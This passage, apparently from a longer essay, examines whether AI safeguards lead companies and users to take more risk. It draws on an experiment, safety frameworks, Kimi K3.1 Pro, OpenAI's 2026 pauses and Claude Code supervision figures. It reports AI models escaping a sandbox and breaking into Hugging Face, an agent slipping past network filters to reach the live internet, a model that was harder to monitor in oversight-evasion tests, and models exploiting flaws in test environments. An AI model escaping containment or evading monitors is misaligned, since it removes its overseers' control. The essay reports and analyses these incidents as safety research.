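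Only players who won or tied the race faced a risk of a setback. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The main regressions covered 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round onward.

If people compensate for added safety, they should choose Unsafe more often when the maximum risk is lower. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to compare the 60% and 90% groups, and found practically no difference between them. If players choose Unsafe equally often at both levels, lowering the maximum from 90% to 60% cuts the risk of a setback by a third, and their behaviour cancels none of that benefit. Players' attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either.

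Players in the 10% group seem to have chosen Unsafe more often than the others, as one would expect from risk compensation, but the difference was not statistically significant in the regressions. Even a real increase could not have fully offset the lower risk. The maximum risk was one-ninth of that in the 90% group, so players would have had to choose Unsafe nine times as often to face the same danger, and players in the 90% group already chose it too often for that to be possible. Safety work was effective in the capped version of Trammell's model because of the same kind of limit.

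The rival's previous choice mattered more than the level of risk. In the fullest versions of the analysis, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. Players whose first choice was Unsafe were also more likely to choose it again later. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these comparisons in advance, so another experiment should test them.

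The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the study's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The same estimates imply that when a player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival had chosen Safe, each step of lead slightly raised the player's odds of choosing Unsafe again, so the effect of position seems to depend on what both players did before.

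The researchers also built a model in which strategies that earn more become more common over time. When payoffs strongly affected which strategies spread, the model clearly predicted risk compensation. Always Unsafe did best at a maximum risk of 10%, starting with Unsafe and then responding to the rival did best at 60%, and starting with Safe and then responding did best at 90%. But in the version that best matched the participants, behaviour was much more random and payoffs had only a weak influence, so people responded to the change in danger far less than they would have by following the best strategies.

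Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should aim to reduce competitive pressure. This goes beyond what they tested, since every participant had a rival and the rules of the race never changed. To find out how much competition contributes, they would need a group that played alone. Each pair also faced only one level of risk, so nobody had the chance to react to an improvement in safety.

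The players were not AI developers, and they risked only their own winnings by cutting corners. An accident with a powerful AI system could also harm the developer's rivals and people outside the race. When others bear most of the loss, a developer has less reason to be careful at any level of danger. But it may also speed up less when the danger falls, because it was already giving up less speed for safety.

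## Safeguards and release decisions at AI companies

Trammell's second condition is that fear of accidents is holding deployment back. The best available evidence on this is what companies decide to release, what they decide to delay and what they decide to do after an accident.

A safeguard causes risk compensation only if it leads a company to release a system, or to let people use it more widely, when the company would otherwise have held back. A release that follows a safeguard doesn't prove this, because companies usually finish their safety work shortly before a launch. Nearly every release therefore follows some new safeguard, including releases that would have happened on the same day without it.

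### Training on human feedback

A language model first learns to predict text. At that stage, it may respond to a question with a list of similar questions, because text on the internet often continues that way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of the model's answers and choose the better one. Developers train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the language model so that the second model rates its answers highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version of this method in 2017, partly to make AI systems do what people want.

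The method also made language models much more useful. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger. That November, the company released ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million users in about two months. Some people who worry about AI risk therefore argue that a safety method made chatbots good enough to sell, and that the money and attention that followed sped up the field. Trammell suggests, more narrowly, that the method's reliability may have made companies comfortable releasing more capable models than they would have otherwise.

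Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work, replied to this criticism in 2023. He argued that the method had little effect on how soon powerful AI would arrive, because companies could have got much of the same improvement in other ways, such as training models to imitate good answers written by people. He added that holding back the method would have hidden how capable the models already were, so progress might have been slower at first and more sudden later. He also argued that researchers needed a simple working method before they could study the harder problem of supervising systems that know more than their supervisors.

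The history fits both accounts. OpenAI had sold access to GPT-3 since 2020 without causing a comparable boom, which suggests that raw ability was not enough. Two weeks before ChatGPT appeared, Meta released Galactica, a model for scientists without training on human feedback, and withdrew its public demo within three days after users showed it inventing facts. But ChatGPT invented facts too, and it was also free and let people hold a conversation. Nobody released the same chatbot without human feedback to see how many people would use it. If Christiano is right that substitutes were close at hand, the method brought the boom forward by months rather than years.

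Training on human feedback reduced some harm per use. OpenAI found that models trained this way produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when told to be respectful. At that rate, total toxic output rises once use grows by more than a third, and chatbot use has grown far more than that. But the training is responsible only for the growth it caused, and most people who use chatbots gain something from them.

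### Rules that tie release to safeguards

The largest AI companies now have written policies that link what they may do with a model to the safeguards in place. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, lists what these policies share. Companies set out when they will test a model, aim not to underestimate its abilities, and commit to halting development if a worrying ability emerges before they can put the right safeguards in place.

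Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. An internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the advice. In May 2026, OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models regulated under the European Union's AI Act and overlaps with the older document.

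Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework works in a similar way. Under its 2025 versions, a model that had reached a "critical capability level" could go on general release only after a company body had judged that the argument for its safety was adequate. Anthropic began with the strictest promise, that it would not train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It dropped that promise when it rewrote its policy in February 2026, partly because its competitors were not making it.

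Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, under its earlier policy, shows how such a rule can speed up a launch. After the safety tests described in its *System Card* (2025), the company had not yet determined whether the model passed the threshold that called for stronger protection against helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It switched on the stronger protection anyway, including measures that make the model harder to steal. Without those safeguards ready, Anthropic would have had to keep testing until it could rule out the danger, so having them may well have brought the launch forward. A less careful company could have released the model under the weaker protection and argued that nobody had shown it was dangerous.

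A safeguard's effect depends heavily on what the company would have done without it. Suppose a model would do $100 million of harm if released without protection, and a filter would prevent 90% of that harm. With the filter, the company is certain to release the model.

| Chance of release without the filter | Expected harm without the filter | Expected harm with the filter | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
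| 100% | $100 million | $10 million | 0% |
| 30% | $30 million | $10 million | 26% |
| 10% | $10 million | $10 million | 100% |
| 5% | $5 million | $10 million | 211% |

The filter lets through 10% of the harm, so it raises total harm only if the chance of releasing the model without it was below 10%. A company that strictly obeys its framework would never release the model unprotected, so the filter raises the harm from its model from zero to $10 million. The more strictly a company follows such a rule, the more clearly its releases fit the pattern of risk compensation.

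The rule can still be good policy. If the model brings its users $200 million of benefits, releasing it with the filter leaves people $190 million better off, much as the hypothetical households gained by moving to the river once a levee protected them. The rule also gives the company a reason to build the filter. Without the rule, a company under pressure from rivals might be in one of the top two rows. However, the benefits and harms may fall on different people, and the calculation is much harder to accept if the harm could be catastrophic.

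Whether total harm falls also depends on the filter working as well as the company thinks. If the filter prevents only half of the harm, the release does $50 million of damage, and total harm rises unless the company was at least 50% likely to release the model without the filter.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a new version of its open-weight model K3. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Once a company publishes them, anyone can download and run the model, and the company can't take it back. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, amid growing fear that AI would lead to more hacking.

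Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training to reduce the model's hacking skills. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws. The release version solved 81%, and the older K3 had solved 33.3%. Moonshot published the weights in early November.

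Attackers can therefore download a much better hacking tool from Moonshot than before, even though the company added a safeguard. But the score rose because of further training. Without the safeguard, it would have risen by 57 points instead of 48, so the safeguard removed about a sixth of the increase.

This is risk compensation only if Moonshot would have kept the weights private had it been unable to make the cuts. That seems unlikely, since it had already published K3, and open weights are a large part of what distinguishes its models from American ones. If it would have published the 90.5% version anyway, the safeguard reduced the harm a little and did not affect the decision to release. The company has not disclosed what it would have done.

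Even if the cuts did lead Moonshot to release Kimi, the release may have added little to what attackers already had. Constantin reports that a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on the same test. The cuts lowered Kimi's score from above that level to below it, which fits Moonshot's stated aim of not extending what freely available models can do. But a single score can't show whether Kimi solves tasks that DeepSeek's model can't, and attackers who have Kimi's weights can train it further on the kind of material Moonshot left out.

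The benefit of the cuts is also likely to be temporary, because another open model will probably pass 90.5% before long. According to The Decoder, the UK's AI Security Institute had estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the leading ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. The institute warned that the growing hacking abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". A company that overestimates a safeguard can switch off a model it runs itself, but it can't recall weights it has published.

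### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped and restarted work several times in 2026 and explained why, so its decisions provide more evidence. In July its models escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment for testing, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new protections, which include stronger barriers between the models and the internet and detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it works. The company estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

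On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large run after putting the new requirements in place. In early September it released GPT-6 Astra, whose launch it had slowed because it couldn't rule out that Astra's hacking abilities had reached the Critical level. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models in tests of whether it could evade oversight. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, to violate security and safety restrictions. Because these two protections had changed in opposite directions, the release doesn't show that better overall safety made OpenAI bolder.

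On 20 September an AI agent in a training run, which was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web, found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with their use of software tools. Its safety case, the structured argument that the work was safe enough to continue, "assumed that the model could not access the live internet", according to a company report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI wrote in the report that the pause would last until it had confirmed the gap was closed and tested the system further.

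KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October without internet access. OpenAI published further details in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to the summary in EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, the company now has teams of its own models try to break out of the training environment, and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release.

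Whether the restart counts as risk compensation depends on what it is compared with. Compared with the eleven days of the pause, the new safeguards led to more training and therefore more danger. Compared with early September, OpenAI was doing much the same work with better protection, which is a safety improvement. The second comparison is better unless OpenAI would have stayed paused permanently without the new controls, which seems unlikely for any company in its position. The restart would be a clearer case of compensation if the tighter containment had led OpenAI to train a more dangerous model than it would have risked under the old containment. OpenAI has not published enough to show whether that happened.

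OpenAI said that demanding stronger evidence of safety slows its releases but gives it more confidence to proceed, according to EconoTimes. That confidence would be necessary for risk compensation, while the delay works against it. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company has also proposed that all developers accept limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, with the limits rising as confidence in safety improves. The developer in Trammell's model similarly adds capability as safety work accumulates, but OpenAI's proposal would bind every company to the same limit. Such a plan can keep danger low if confidence grows no faster than actual safety. On 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, so the company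 may again have been somewhat more confident than its protection justified.

### How much companies hold back

Fear of accidents now holds back at least one leading AI company, which partly answers the objection that developers release systems as fast as they can. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that in late September OpenAI decided not to release a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

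But the delays are short. One of the two general pauses lasted about two weeks and the other eleven days, and by December a successor to the shelved model was on sale. This limits how much harm earlier release alone could do. Suppose a model is used for twelve months before its replacement arrives, or ten if safety concerns delay its release by two months. A safeguard that removes the whole delay lengthens use by 20%, so it still reduces total harm if it cuts the harm per month of use by more than a sixth. The calculation leaves out any harm from giving the rest of society less time to prepare and any effect on rivals, who may hurry if they see OpenAI release sooner.

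OpenAI said its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. In the laboratory race described earlier, players responded more to what their rival had just done than to the level of danger, and companies may do the same. If so, a change in a competitor's schedule could easily hide the effect of a safeguard on a release date.

Anthropic took a different position in August, saying that a pause on its most capable models would not be required if developers followed the safeguards in a 186-page report it had written, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This seems to imply that a pause might be needed without those safeguards, which would make it one of the few public statements about what a company would do without them. But it is an argument about policy, and a company that wants to keep training has an obvious reason to make it.

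Better evidence would come from the companies' own plans. If a company recorded, before a safeguard was ready, when it planned to release a model and what it would do if the safeguard failed, outsiders could compare those plans with what happened. They could also check whether launches came sooner after a cheap safeguard than after an expensive one, or whether models that narrowly passed a safety review reached more users than models that narrowly failed. Companies publish the tests a model passed but seldom their original release schedule.

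### Anthropic's suspension of internet access

Anthropic became more cautious after incidents of its own. On 9 October 2026 it reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new detector that looks for attempts to escape a test environment or unexpected access to the internet, blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also searched the records of recent evaluations and found that models had exploited several mistakes in how staff had set up the test environments, but none of these had led to a break-in elsewhere.

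Anthropic reacted to danger it had just noticed, like the Swedish drivers who took more care when their country changed sides of the road. In Trammell's terms, it learned that its systems were less safe than it had believed and cut back. This makes it more plausible that companies would also do more when they believe their systems have become safer, but it doesn't prove it, since an embarrassing accident calls for a public response in a way that a quiet improvement doesn't. The suspension applied only to internal tests, not to the models Anthropic sells. By testing without the live internet, Anthropic may even learn less about how Claude behaves once customers connect it to real websites.

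### Checking the work less

Users can take more risk too, by checking an AI system's work less carefully or letting it act without asking. Suppose an AI agent that writes software makes two harmful mistakes in every 100 actions, and its user checks 80% of the actions and catches every mistake in them. That leaves 0.4 mistakes per 100 actions. If a new version makes only one mistake per 100 actions but the user now checks only 60% of them, 0.4 mistakes still get through. The reduced checking has fully offset the improvement, but the user has saved time and may think the trade worthwhile.

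An experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, published as a working paper in 2022, comes closest to measuring this. He randomly assigned 181 professional recruiters a higher- or lower-quality AI to help them assess job applications. Those with the better AI spent less time and effort on each application and more often accepted its recommendation automatically. Their assessments were also less accurate than those of the recruiters with the worse AI, so they more than offset the benefit of the better AI. The tasks were short and the recruiters had no stake in whom an employer hired, so the result may not carry over to work where mistakes have consequences. The systems were also far weaker than today's, and a person who stops checking an AI that is nearly always right can't add many errors.

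Newer evidence from real work is less clear. Lee and colleagues, at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, surveyed 319 office and professional workers in 2025 about 936 times they had used AI. People with more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically about its output, while those with more confidence in themselves reported thinking more critically. But people may trust AI most on easy tasks, where there is less to check, and the survey didn't measure mistakes.

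Anthropic published figures in February 2026 on how people supervise Claude Code, its software agent. New users let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. The greater use of automatic approval looks like the decline in attention among drivers of partly automated cars, but experienced users seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when it went wrong. This may catch as many serious mistakes as approving each step, or fewer.

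The AI agent's longest stretches of work without a human reply nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was gradual, with no jumps when new models came out. Some jumps would be likely if people were responding mainly to each model's better reliability, so growing familiarity or more ambitious tasks may explain much of the increase. People who found the agent unreliable may also have stopped using it, leaving the more trusting ones among the experienced users.

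Both sets of figures measure how closely people watch the agents, but not how much damage people fail to catch. A company could measure that damage by randomly giving some of its programmers a more reliable version of the same agent for several months and counting the serious faults that reach customers. It would also have to measure how much work people hand over, because someone who gives an agent ten times as many tasks can cause more total harm even while checking each one as carefully as before.
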